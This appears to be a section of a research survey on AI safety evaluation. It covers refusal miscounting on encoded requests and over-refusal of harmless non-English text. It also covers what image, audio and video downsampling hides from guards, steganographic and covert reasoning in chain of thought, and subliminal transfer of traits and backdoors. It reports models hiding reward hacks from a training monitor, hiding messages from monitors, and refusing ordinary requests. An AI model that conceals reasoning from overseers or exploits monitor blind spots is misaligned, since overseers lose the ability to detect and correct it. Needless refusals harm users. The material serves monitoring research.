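Refusal rates also depend on how testers classify confused answers. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, an AI judge counted a response as a refusal if it only repeated the encoded text or was unrelated to the request. Two other AI models checked a sample and estimated that 63% and 49% of the judge's "refusals" were repetitions or irrelevant answers. The researchers relied on look-alike text because leaving out the repetitions barely changed the gaps for that encoding. Irrelevant answers remain in the counts, though, so some refusals in the tables may be failures to understand the task.

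The same behavior can look alarming if irrelevant answers don't count as refusals. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) gave ten open models 200 harmful requests in Arabic script and in Arabizi, the informal way of writing Arabic with Latin letters and digits. The average refusal rate fell from 93.2% in Arabic script to 25.4% in Arabizi. But only 5.0% of the Arabizi responses addressed the request without refusing, while 64.2% were irrelevant. If irrelevant answers counted as refusals, the Arabizi rate would be about 90%.

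The models often produced these off-topic answers even though they could work out what the request meant. In a multiple-choice test that didn't allow refusals, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the right meaning of an Arabizi request 78.5% of the time. Outside that test, it refused only 5% of the requests. No more than 4.5% of any model's responses to any rewritten form contained specific harmful content, so the low refusal rate made the immediate danger look greater than it was.

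In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) found that five small open models appeared safer on encoded requests largely because they misunderstood them. Encoding harmful requests reduced the share of responses that gave harmful help from 22.9% to 0.1%, but the models misunderstood 65.6% of the encoded requests. One answered a request about attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce. Of the 343 plain requests that had produced harmful help, 299 led to misunderstandings when encoded and only 34 to safe responses. A model that reads the encoding better would lose this protection. Maddula did not test harmless requests, so the results cannot show whether the models would have misunderstood those just as often.

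### Harmless controls in other tests

In 2023, Wei and colleagues ran one harmless prompt as a control alongside their attacks and noticed that a model sometimes refused it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* later reviewed eleven papers on attacks that transform a request. Only one reported how often models wrongly treated harmless requests as unsafe after the same transformation, and the rate there reached 40%.

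Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, used harmless text differently, asking commercial models only to decode it. With one simple cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced 99% of harmless texts exactly but only 64% of harmful instructions. GPT-4o reproduced 90% and 76%, respectively. The comparison is rough because the harmless texts differed from the harmful ones in style and subject, but it suggests that Claude was reacting at least partly to the content.

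Guards need the same control. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) put matched harmful and harmless Russian requests through eight kinds of disguise and rewriting. Llama Guard 4 blocked 62% of the harmful requests in clean text and 84% in altered text, but its false-positive rate also rose from 7% to 24%. The harm gap, which is the difference between the two rates, therefore grew only from 0.55 to 0.60. The researchers' own guard had a false-positive rate of 1.6% on clean text and 13.9% on altered text. They built both the guard and the test, so the guard's ranking against competitors deserves some caution, but they had little reason to exaggerate its false alarms.

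The largest models of 2026 remain almost untested in this respect. Gupta and Tanwisuth included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with only 28 to 30 requests each, all in plain text. Nobody seems to have published a harm gap on encoded text for any of them. The four small models above behave so differently that they offer little basis for predicting the gap in larger ones.

### Is it right to refuse odd-looking text anyway?

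Refusing all look-alike text is arguably sensible, because few honest users mix alphabets within a word, but how many harmless messages this blocks depends on who sends such text. Suppose a model refuses 99% of messages in some encoding, whether or not they are harmful. If one in ten is harmful, then out of 1,000 messages it would refuse 99 harmful ones and 891 harmless ones. If nine in ten were harmful, it would refuse 891 harmful ones and 99 harmless ones.

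Even an operator who accepts that drawback should not rely on a model's general tendency to refuse strange text. Llama refused 99% of harmful requests in look-alike characters but only 59% in bold letters. An ordinary software filter that rejects particular characters would be more predictable, and users could learn why it rejected their message.

Text that looks odd to a developer may also be ordinary to the person writing it. Arabic and Hindi speakers routinely write in Latin letters online, and text copied between websites can contain look-alike or invisible characters. HiveTraceGuard-Pro had its highest false-positive rate, 26.2%, on text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, an easy mistake for anyone who switches between Russian and English.

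Speakers of less common languages can face unnecessary refusals even in their standard script. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested four open models in five Indian languages. The models refused 6.9% of harmless requests. Telling the models that the conversation was a safety test raised this to 11.3%, compared with an increase of only 1.1 points in English. In *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts. The main difference from English was that models gave more off-target answers in the African languages.

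Models can also fail these users by refusing too little. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that, in languages with little training data, models often answer harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The harm gap shrinks there because models refuse fewer harmful requests, so training them to refuse less would make the problem worse.

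## What do models miss in images, sound and video?

A text guard usually receives every character of an encoded message, even when it can't interpret them. But software often discards part of an image, recording or video before any model receives it. It shrinks large pictures, removes the highest frequencies from recordings and reduces videos to a small number of still frames. A person can't tell from the original which details the model received.

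### How an image loses detail

LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, takes images 336 pixels wide. If someone gives it a scanned page 3,000 pixels wide, the software shrinks the page by a factor of 3,000 / 336, or about 8.9. Letters 12 pixels high become about 1.3 pixels high, which is too small to keep their shapes. A black stroke two pixels wide covers less than a quarter of the width of a new pixel, so averaging turns it pale gray.

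The model then cuts the small image into patches 14 pixels wide. Each patch covers a square about 125 pixels wide on the original page. If the lines of text are 22 pixels apart, a single vector has to represent more than five of them. The edge of a patch can also cut through a letter or an object, so moving the picture by a few pixels changes which features share a patch.

Models that accept large images at full size avoid the shrinking but have many more patches to deal with. Attention gives each patch a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If one patch is relevant and has a score of s, while the other n − 1 patches have a score of 0, the relevant patch gets:

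weight = eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

If one patch's attention score is 5 higher than every other patch's, it receives 43% of the attention among 196 patches but only 3% among 4,784, the most that recent Claude models accept. A trained model may avoid this dilution by learning to give relevant patches higher scores.

Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, tried to separate these causes in ten open models, using 1,000 questions from five existing benchmarks. They either enlarged each image, which adds pixels but no detail, or placed the unchanged image on a larger white canvas. Extending the canvas in both directions lowered accuracy by at most 10%. Extending it in only one direction lowered accuracy by 5% to 18%, although it produced fewer patches. If dilution were the main problem, accuracy should have fallen more on the canvas with more patches. The researchers conclude that the unusual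 shape interferes with how models track each patch's position.

Patch boundaries don't seem to be the main cause either. In models that don't resize images, a picture in the top-left corner of the canvas keeps its original patch boundaries, yet most models did better with the picture in the center.

Many errors depended on which version of the image the model was given. Llama 3.2 got about half of the questions wrong on the original images. It got 11.4% of all questions wrong on every version, and 38.7% wrong on the original but right on at least one altered version. Some of those corrections are probably luck, because a model that guesses gets several more chances to be right.

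### How small is too small?

*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) measured the smallest text that seven recent models can read. The services that run these models handle large images differently. Newer Claude models shrink an image until its long side is at most 2,576 pixels and it fits the patch limit. Gemini turns any image into a limited number of tokens, 1,120 by default. The two OpenAI models in the test keep images at full size by default but reject very large ones.

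The test worked like an eye exam. Each image showed a random five-character code on a white label, with a red ring around it so the model didn't have to search for it. The researchers printed the codes at ten text sizes on plain gray backgrounds of four sizes. The table gives the capital-letter height, in pixels on the original image, at which the model read half the codes correctly.

| Model | Setting | Image 1,024 pixels wide | 4,096 pixels | 8,000 pixels |
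|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Default | 4.7 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Default | 4.2 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | High (same as default) | 4.8 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High (same as default) | 4.2 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| | Low | 4.4 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Default | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 | Rejected |
| | High (shrinks large images) | 4.1 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Default | 4.3 | 4 to 6 | Rejected |
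| | High (shrinks large images) | 4.2 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Default | 5.4 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

For Claude, resizing explains most of the loss. An older Claude limit shrinks the largest test image 1.74 times more than the current one. Under that limit, the smallest readable text was 1.73 times larger for Haiku and 1.78 times larger for Sonnet. Resizing cannot explain all of Qwen's loss. The service kept images up to 4,096 pixels wide at full size, yet the smallest readable text grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels. Attention dilution is one possible reason, but the test cannot confirm it.

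These limits are optimistic for real documents and photos because the codes were clearly printed and easy to find, and a model at the limit still failed half the time. Vohra and Xu also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photos. They sent each photo whole, then as an overview with up to nine enlarged sections (tiles). Tiles raised accuracy from 72.4% to 83.5% for Sonnet and from 68.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the one set of photos with marked targets, the typical target was 36 pixels across, well above the reading limits. Tiles still raised accuracy on that set by 8 to 18 percentage points for Claude and Gemini.

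GPT-6.1 Sol gained even more, from 50.7% to 83.7%, but mainly because the service had rejected 215 of the whole photos. On photos Claude had received at full size, tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. A small object can therefore be hard for a model to use even when resizing has not removed it.

For monitoring, how a model responds when it misses a detail may matter as much as how often it misses one. The researchers looked at questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photo. Claude and Gemini both answered that they could not tell, an option in every question, in about half of these cases. But Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of them, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude. An operator could therefore use an unsure reply from Claude as a signal to look closer, while Gemini would often give no such warning. All models ran at a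 low reasoning level and answered each question once, so the rates might differ in other conditions.

### Errors of perception and expectation

Kelly and colleagues found that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in their test of easy tasks. The two largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI model assigned these causes, and a second model attributed 72% of the wrong answers to perception. Perception's share partly reflects the choice of questions, because 58% of them include an image.

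Models averaged 98% on arithmetic and symbol tasks and 83% on vision tasks. People scored lower on arithmetic and symbols (76%) than on vision (84%), but they answered a larger set of questions, so only the order is comparable. More reasoning also helped much less on vision tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, it did far worse on arithmetic and symbols but lost only 3 points on vision.

The best recent models still do well. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on the vision tasks, even though all 16 attempts at a task had to be right. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%.

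The share of errors that come from perception also depends on the task. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception, 41% to inferring something the image does not directly show, and 5% to reasoning.

Sometimes an image shows an object clearly, but the model reports the object that would usually be there instead. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested eleven open models on images that contradict a common expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They counted only cases in which the model would give the expected answer without an image. When the image was clear, the models' answers matched it between 64% and 82% of the time.

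Blurring only the unexpected object made most models more likely to give the expected answer. Graying out an area of the same size elsewhere in the picture had almost no effect, so the models were relying on the object itself. The researchers also found a small group of attention components that carry information about the object into the answer, but strengthening them corrected only 12% to 33% of the cases in which a model had given the expected answer instead of the one shown. This resembles an enforcement failure in a guard, and a sharper image may not fix it. Sharpening the object or cropping the picture around it did not make these open models more likely to answer according to the image.

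### Content that appears only in a smaller image

Shrinking an image can also remove damage. Three of the models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested take images at a fixed size of 336 or 224 pixels. Blurring the original picture barely affected their answers, because shrinking removed most of the blur. The same blur had a clear effect when applied after resizing. A person may therefore see a blurred picture when the model receives a fairly sharp one.

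Models miss content in some pictures that they can recognize once the picture is shrunk. Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, made 112 images in which the broad pattern of light and dark in an ordinary scene forms a word or an object. People can find it by squinting or stepping back. When asked directly what was hidden, none of the eleven models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found more than 5.4% of the words or objects. Even when the question named the hidden content, no model recognized more than 10.7%. Shrinking the images to 32–128 pixels raised accuracy to 91–100%. The researchers argue that fine texture dominates what the model receives at full size, and that shrinking removes this texture but keeps the broad pattern.

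The remedy does not work for every model. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, tried it on a two-billion-parameter Qwen model, and accuracy fell from 17.0% to 2.7%. When they instead gave the model seven versions of each picture, such as one with higher contrast and one with only outlines, it found 98.2% of the hidden content. But they counted an image as solved if any version produced the right answer, so the result does not show that the model could identify which of its answers was right.

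Chen and Soydaner focused mainly on hateful words and symbols hidden in this way. They report an earlier test in which six moderation classifiers detected at most about a quarter of such images. Hiding only partly explains the low detection rates, because four of the six also missed more than half of the same hateful messages in plain view. The effect of hiding is clearest for Q16, which flagged 70% and 85% of two sets of openly displayed messages but only 21% and 25% of the hidden ones.

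A trained detector chooses among the seven versions and compares them with a library of known words and symbols. On 1,170 test images, it missed 41 hateful ones and wrongly flagged 17 harmless digits. It did worse on kinds of symbols it had not been trained on.

### What transcripts leave out of sound

Digital sound is a long series of measurements of a sound wave. Capturing a tone takes more than two measurements per cycle, so the sampling rate sets an upper limit:

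highest frequency < sampling rate / 2

A 16 kHz recording has 16,000 measurements per second, so it can't capture sound above 8 kHz, although young people can hear up to about 20 kHz. If the recorder doesn't filter out higher tones first, they appear at the wrong pitch, so a 9 kHz tone shows up at 16 − 9 = 7 kHz. Speech recognition systems such as OpenAI's Whisper use 16 kHz because speech remains easy to understand without the higher frequencies. Nobody seems to have published a test of how much harmful sound a monitor misses because of this limit.

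Transcribing audio removes gunshots, screams and the speaker's apparent age, just as transcribing an image for a text-only guard removes its visual content. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) presents a guard that analyzes the sound and a transcript separately, then combines the results. On harmful sounds without speech, it identified the right category 87.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for Gemini 3 and 72.0% for GPT-Audio, which both received the audio directly. A separate analysis reports 81.5% for AudioGuard and 57.3% for Gemini on what appears to be the same task, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

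The gap was larger for speech in which the voice affects the risk, such as sexual content in a child's voice. AudioGuard scored 83.2%, Gemini 35.7% and GPT-Audio 28.9%. A guard had to identify both the voice and the harmful content for an answer to count as correct, so Gemini might have blocked some of the clips that counted as errors.

Kang and colleagues built both AudioGuard and the test, and they kept only unsafe clips that a moderation system had missed when given just the transcript. The test therefore understates how useful transcripts are in ordinary moderation. On four existing tests, AudioGuard led the best alternative by only 1 to 6 points.

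### What happens between video frames

Most video models receive a sample of still frames. If an event starts at a random moment, the chance that at least one frame captures it is:

chance = event length / time between frames

A model that samples video frames at regular intervals will always capture an event that lasts longer than the gap between frames, but it can miss a shorter one. At one frame per second, a half-second event has a 50% chance of being captured. Many models take a fixed number of frames regardless of the video's length, so the gap is wider in longer videos. With 16 frames, the gap is 7.5 seconds in a two-minute video, and the chance of capturing the half-second event is about 7%. In an hour-long video, the gap is 225 seconds and the chance is about 0.2%.

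Models also compress each frame to make room for the others. A common method merges a 14 × 14 grid of patches into a 7 × 7 grid, which leaves a quarter of the tokens and blurs small details.

In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) inserted violent, criminal or pornographic material into ordinary videos and asked five open models whether it was there. People could see the material clearly, but in most tests the models failed to report it more than 90% of the time. The models often missed material that was present in every frame, so gaps between frames cannot fully explain the failures.

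For one model, the researchers compared the full system with its visual encoder, the part that first processes the frames. The encoder alone recognized the harmful videos much more often, so the model had evidently received information that it did not use in its answer. Even when models detected harmful material, they could misdirect a human reviewer. In a handful of examples, they gave the wrong times for where the material appeared, and several of those times were after the end of the video.

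Cao and colleagues tested fairly small models that are now old, and they inserted the material in ways designed to exploit known weaknesses. These rates therefore do not show how often current services miss harmful scenes in ordinary videos.

### When a monitor and an agent receive different versions of a screen

AI agents that operate computers often work from screenshots. An operator might give the monitor the same screenshots at a lower resolution to save money. In the eye exam, Gemini 3.8 Flash could read letters 7.5 pixels high on an image 4,096 pixels wide at its default setting, but needed 13.2 pixels at its lowest setting. If the agent and the monitor were both this model, with the agent at the default setting and the monitor at the lowest, the agent could probably read letters 10 pixels high that the monitor usually could not. The monitor could then miss an instruction that the agent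 follows. No public test of this mismatch seems to exist, so the example is an inference from the reading limits.

A monitor that sees a sharper image than the agent does may raise a false alarm about an instruction the agent cannot read. But it can also notice when the agent has misread a price or overlooked a warning. Higher resolution is usually safer for a monitor, though the hidden pictures in *SemVink* show that a larger image can hide details that a smaller one reveals.

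Resizing can also be a security problem. Vohra and Xu cite a 2025 report from the security company Trail of Bits showing that resizing can change what appears in an image.

*Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) argues that developers should treat an agent's perception errors as security flaws, because an agent that misreads the screen may approve an action it would otherwise refuse. The paper proposes a guard that works independently of the agent's perception. It checks the part of the screen the agent is about to act on and, separately, the agent's stated reason for the action. The guard still needs an image sharp enough to show what the agent is about to click.

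## Can a model hide information in text that its monitor reads?

A language model can hide a short message in ordinary-looking text, and a monitor that reads every word may not notice. Hiding a long calculation this way is much harder, and current models usually fail. The difference matters because many safety plans rely on a monitor reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

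Text can leave a monitor uninformed in three ways:

| Case | What the monitor receives | Could a better reader recover the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden message | Ordinary-looking text that carries something extra | Yes, with the right decoding rule |
| Coded reasoning | Text that is openly unreadable | Perhaps, and even a reader who can't decode it can tell that something is there |
| Omitted reasoning | Readable text that leaves out part of what led to the answer | No, because the text does not contain it |

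Only the hidden message is steganography, which depends on nobody noticing that there is a message. Omitted reasoning is not a representation problem, because no change to the monitor's tokenizer or decoding ability would reveal it.

Researchers use these terms differently. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) counts steganography as one form of "encoded reasoning", alongside newly invented languages and "alien" reasoning, which uses concepts that have no straightforward translation. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) reserve "encoded reasoning" for illegible reasoning that is not disguised as innocent text. This report calls that coded reasoning.

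### Reasoning that a model leaves out

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore lose reward for writing about a hack as well as for carrying one out.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

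If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement even though the total number of shortcuts had increased.

The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the explanation is fairly well supported, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

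OpenAI had run into the same problem in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* showed that GPT-4o could read a stronger model's chain of thought and catch it taking shortcuts. It also showed that adding such a monitor to the training reward could improve the model when the training pressure was light. But as Schulz and colleagues note, training against the monitor also taught the model to obscure the reasoning that the monitor penalized.

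A model can leave out of its chain of thought only the reasoning it can do without writing it down. For a task that takes many steps, it may have to use the chain of thought as working memory. If the reasoning needed for such a task is missing from the text, a monitor can infer that the model probably isn't doing it. This inference fails if the model can hide the reasoning inside text about something else.

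### How different may a hidden message look?

Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gives a standard definition of secure hiding. It treats detection as a statistical test between two sources, one that produces ordinary text and another that produces text with hidden messages. Let P(x) be the probability that the ordinary source produces a text x, and Q(x) the probability that the message-carrying source does. The definition measures security by the divergence between them, also called relative entropy:

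D = sum over all x of P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. If D is 0, the two sources produce each text with the same probability. The hiding is then perfectly secure, meaning that no detector can do better than chance, however much computing power it has. If D is small but positive, a detector can do only slightly better than chance.

A detector's advantage over chance is the share of message-carrying texts that it flags minus its false-positive rate. A result known as Pinsker's inequality gives the limit:

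advantage ≤ √(D / 2)

For a divergence of 0.02 nats, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% could therefore catch at most 15% of the texts with hidden messages. If half the texts had hidden messages, it would be right at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Suppose an ordinary writer picks each of two interchangeable words half the time, while a writer who is hiding messages picks one of them 60% of the time. With one such choice per text, the divergence is:

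D = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.4) ≈ 0.02

The best possible detector flags every text that contains the favored word. It catches 60% of the texts that carry a message and wrongly flags 50% of the ordinary ones, an advantage of 10 percentage points.

A message that is nearly undetectable in one reply may be fairly easy to detect across a long record, because the divergences of independent texts add up. 100 of these texts have a total divergence of about 2 nats, at which point the inequality no longer limits the detector. A monitor that flagged any batch of 100 in which the favored word appeared at least 55 times would catch about 87% of message-carrying batches and wrongly flag about 18% of ordinary ones.

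In practice, the monitor also needs a reference for ordinary text from that source. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) points out that classical detectors depend on one. A language model may not have one, because its normal output changes with every prompt and update. The paper proposes measuring how the text affects its readers instead. If a reader who can decode the text acts on it more successfully than one who can't, the difference is evidence of a hidden message. This could work even if D is 0, but someone would have to identify and observe a reader who can decode the text.

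### Passing a short message

Current models can pass hidden messages when someone tells them how. Schulz and colleagues asked eight leading models to begin an answer to a real user's question while concealing ten given values in it. They disabled the models' separate reasoning, so the models had to do all the work in the answer itself. Another model, GPT-5-mini, monitored the answers, rating each from 1 to 10 for content that seemed to have some purpose other than answering the question. An answer counted as covert if it scored 3 or less.

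Several combinations of model and hiding method were both accurate and covert. When models succeeded, they encoded the last values about as reliably as the first. The eight included no Claude models, which often refused to attempt the task. The monitor was also fairly small and judged answers one at a time, so the test provides little evidence about a monitor that can compare many outputs from the same model.

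A model can be trained to hide information in its text with little obvious damage to its other abilities. In *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026), researchers fine-tuned five open models to hide 32-bit secrets, enough to distinguish about four billion values. Average scores on ordinary ability tests fell by 0.8% to 6.4%, so these tests would be a poor way to detect such a model, but probes on the models' activations detected all five.

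Cachin's definition assumes an adversary that only reads the text, but a monitor may also be able to change it. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) tested this on 104 messages that a program had hidden through word choice. Rewriting every reply prevented full recovery of 103 messages. The same rewriting, applied only to replies that a detector had flagged, prevented full recovery of one, because the detector had a strict limit on false alarms and missed nearly all of the messages. These results cover only one method of hiding, and part of a message may survive even when the whole doesn't.

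### Hiding a calculation

Covert reasoning takes more than copying a known value into a text, because the model must read back what it hid earlier, work out the next step and hide the new result, all while writing sensibly about something else. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed this in a production model. Zolkowski and others reported in 2025 that leading models could pass hidden messages, but their best result for hidden reasoning was tracking one yes-or-no value through a few updates. Schulz and colleagues repeated that work and concluded that the small benefit probably did not come from hidden reasoning.

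The paper's own experiments gave models hidden tasks that have to be solved step by step. In one, a ball starts under one of five cups, and the model must follow it as the cups move. The experiments compared three abilities: passing a hidden message, reasoning in an unreadable code with no attempt to disguise it, and reasoning covertly inside an answer to an unrelated question.

With only instructions and examples, none of the eight models reasoned covertly in general text. They usually encoded the first few steps correctly, but then their accuracy fell to chance. They probably worked out a few steps internally and wrote down the results, which is just passing a message. Coded reasoning did little better on the cup task, even though the code did not have to look innocent. Only GPT-5.5 was more accurate with it than when it answered immediately.

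Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The researchers rewarded a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for encoding the right values and reduced the reward if the monitor found the text suspicious. The hidden task was to track a yes-or-no value through five updates. The model learned coded reasoning almost immediately and message passing within about 100 training steps. After 760 steps of training in covert reasoning, it encoded 69% of the values correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The monitor's penalty doesn't explain the failure to learn covert reasoning, because the model faced the same penalty when it learned to pass messages.

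A model may fail under reinforcement learning because it never happens to produce the right behavior, so the researchers also trained six models directly on finished examples. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to encode 95% of the values correctly. For models that didn't reach 95%, it gives the length of training and the final accuracy. Guessing would score 33% on the running total and 20% on the cup task.

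| Model | Running total: message | Running total: covert reasoning | Cup task: message | Cup task: covert reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not after 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not after 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 2,100 | Not after 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | Not after 19,000 (50%) |
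| Inkling | 1,000 | Not after 2,000 (36%) | Not tested | Not tested |

Every model learned coded reasoning within 200 steps. When models learned covert reasoning at all, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as much training as they did to pass a message. They readily learned each part separately, so the difficulty seems to be doing both at once. Schulz and colleagues suspect that a model cannot easily decode, calculate, encode and write ordinary text while producing a single token, but they did not test this.

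Some models did reason covertly when the visible task was to try out different ways of packing a bag. Many of the choices in such an answer are arbitrary, so they can carry hidden information. GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden yes-or-no value through 24 updates without an encoding error and gave the right final answer 92% of the time. When it had to answer immediately, it was right only 46% of the time, about the same as guessing. The other eight models failed. The Qwen model that had struggled with general text learned the packing version perfectly in about 20 steps of reinforcement learning.

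The researchers then rewarded only the final answer, which is closer to how companies train models. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed at chance. A 397-billion-parameter version reached 100% within 30 steps and used the hidden encoding correctly throughout, although nothing rewarded it for doing so. The encoding was in its instructions, but the model discovered on its own that using it helped.

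To check whether trained models used their hidden notes, the team changed one value partway through. After the first few steps, no successful model recovered the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, and the others lost track of the sequence. This is good evidence that the hidden text served as working memory, though the altered notes were unlike anything in training, which could have disrupted the models' output.

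Schulz and colleagues find the overall result reassuring for chain-of-thought monitoring, and that seems right for today's models. The hidden tasks were far simpler than planning something harmful, and the models had a lot of help. But the researchers used their strongest training methods mostly on small and medium-sized models, and only larger or more capable models succeeded in some of the harder conditions. AI agents' records also contain many arbitrary choices, such as variable names in code, so the packing task may be less unusual than it seems.

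Another possible reason nobody has observed covert reasoning in production is that models have little control over what they write in their chain of thought. Cheng reports that Google's models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of it than any current model. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the test did not exist yet.

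Coded reasoning is easier to learn but easier to notice. An operator can treat an unreadable chain of thought as a warning, even without knowing what it contains. Researchers are trying to translate such text with tools that examine a model's internal computations. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes a model built to reason in encrypted text as a test case for these tools.

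### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Text can also affect a model in ways no reader would expect from its content, even if nobody meant to hide anything. In 2025, Cloud and others reported that one model can pick up another's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, which they called subliminal learning.

A typical experiment starts with two copies of the same model. The researchers tell one copy, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers and train the other copy, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. After this training, the student names cats more often when asked for its favorite animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or chains of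 thought instead of numbers.

Inspecting the content does not reveal this, because the content never mentions cats. Companies often train models on other models' output, so an unwanted trait might get through even a filter that removes every objectionable sentence.

A simplified calculation shows why identical starting weights help. Suppose the student has weights θ, and the teacher has slightly different weights, θ + Δ. For a small change, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step moves the student's weights by:

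step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is:

Δ · step = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whatever data the teacher produced. Imitating the teacher on number lists therefore tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, which may also change the student's answers about animals. The calculation doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will transfer, and it doesn't apply if the two models start with different weights.

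Blank and colleagues traced the effect in two open models of four and seven billion parameters. They computed a vector from the difference between the teacher's activations with and without the instruction to love an animal, as Wolf and colleagues did for refusal. As the student trained on the numbers, its activations shifted further in the direction of that vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

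This also helped predict which traits would transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector to an untrained model did not make it prefer that animal, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either. But a single vector probably isn't the whole explanation. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that students could also pick up skills and backdoors (behaviors that appear only in response to a trigger). In one letter-counting test, the best single vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, while subliminal training raised it to 59.8%.

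### How much do the two models need to have in common?

Early experiments suggested that subliminal learning works only between models with the same starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it can also occur between different models but is usually much weaker. They trained thousands of small students on numbers generated by teachers with a favorite animal and compared them with control students, whose numbers came from models without the preference. The table covers Pythia, a family of open research models, and OLMo. The last column includes only students that were more likely to name the animal than any control student.

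| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

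Few students would beat every control by chance, so the effect is real even in the weakest rows. The contrast was smaller within the OLMo family, where the median increase was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models with different starting weights and training data. Most of the detailed tests used a model with 160 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after the student had trained long enough to damage its general language ability.

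Transfer between different models was more reliable with another common training method, in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The text didn't mention bears, but the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the calculation, the effect dropped sharply. This suggests that the names' probabilities carried much of the signal, and a monitor that receives only the text has no access to those probabilities.

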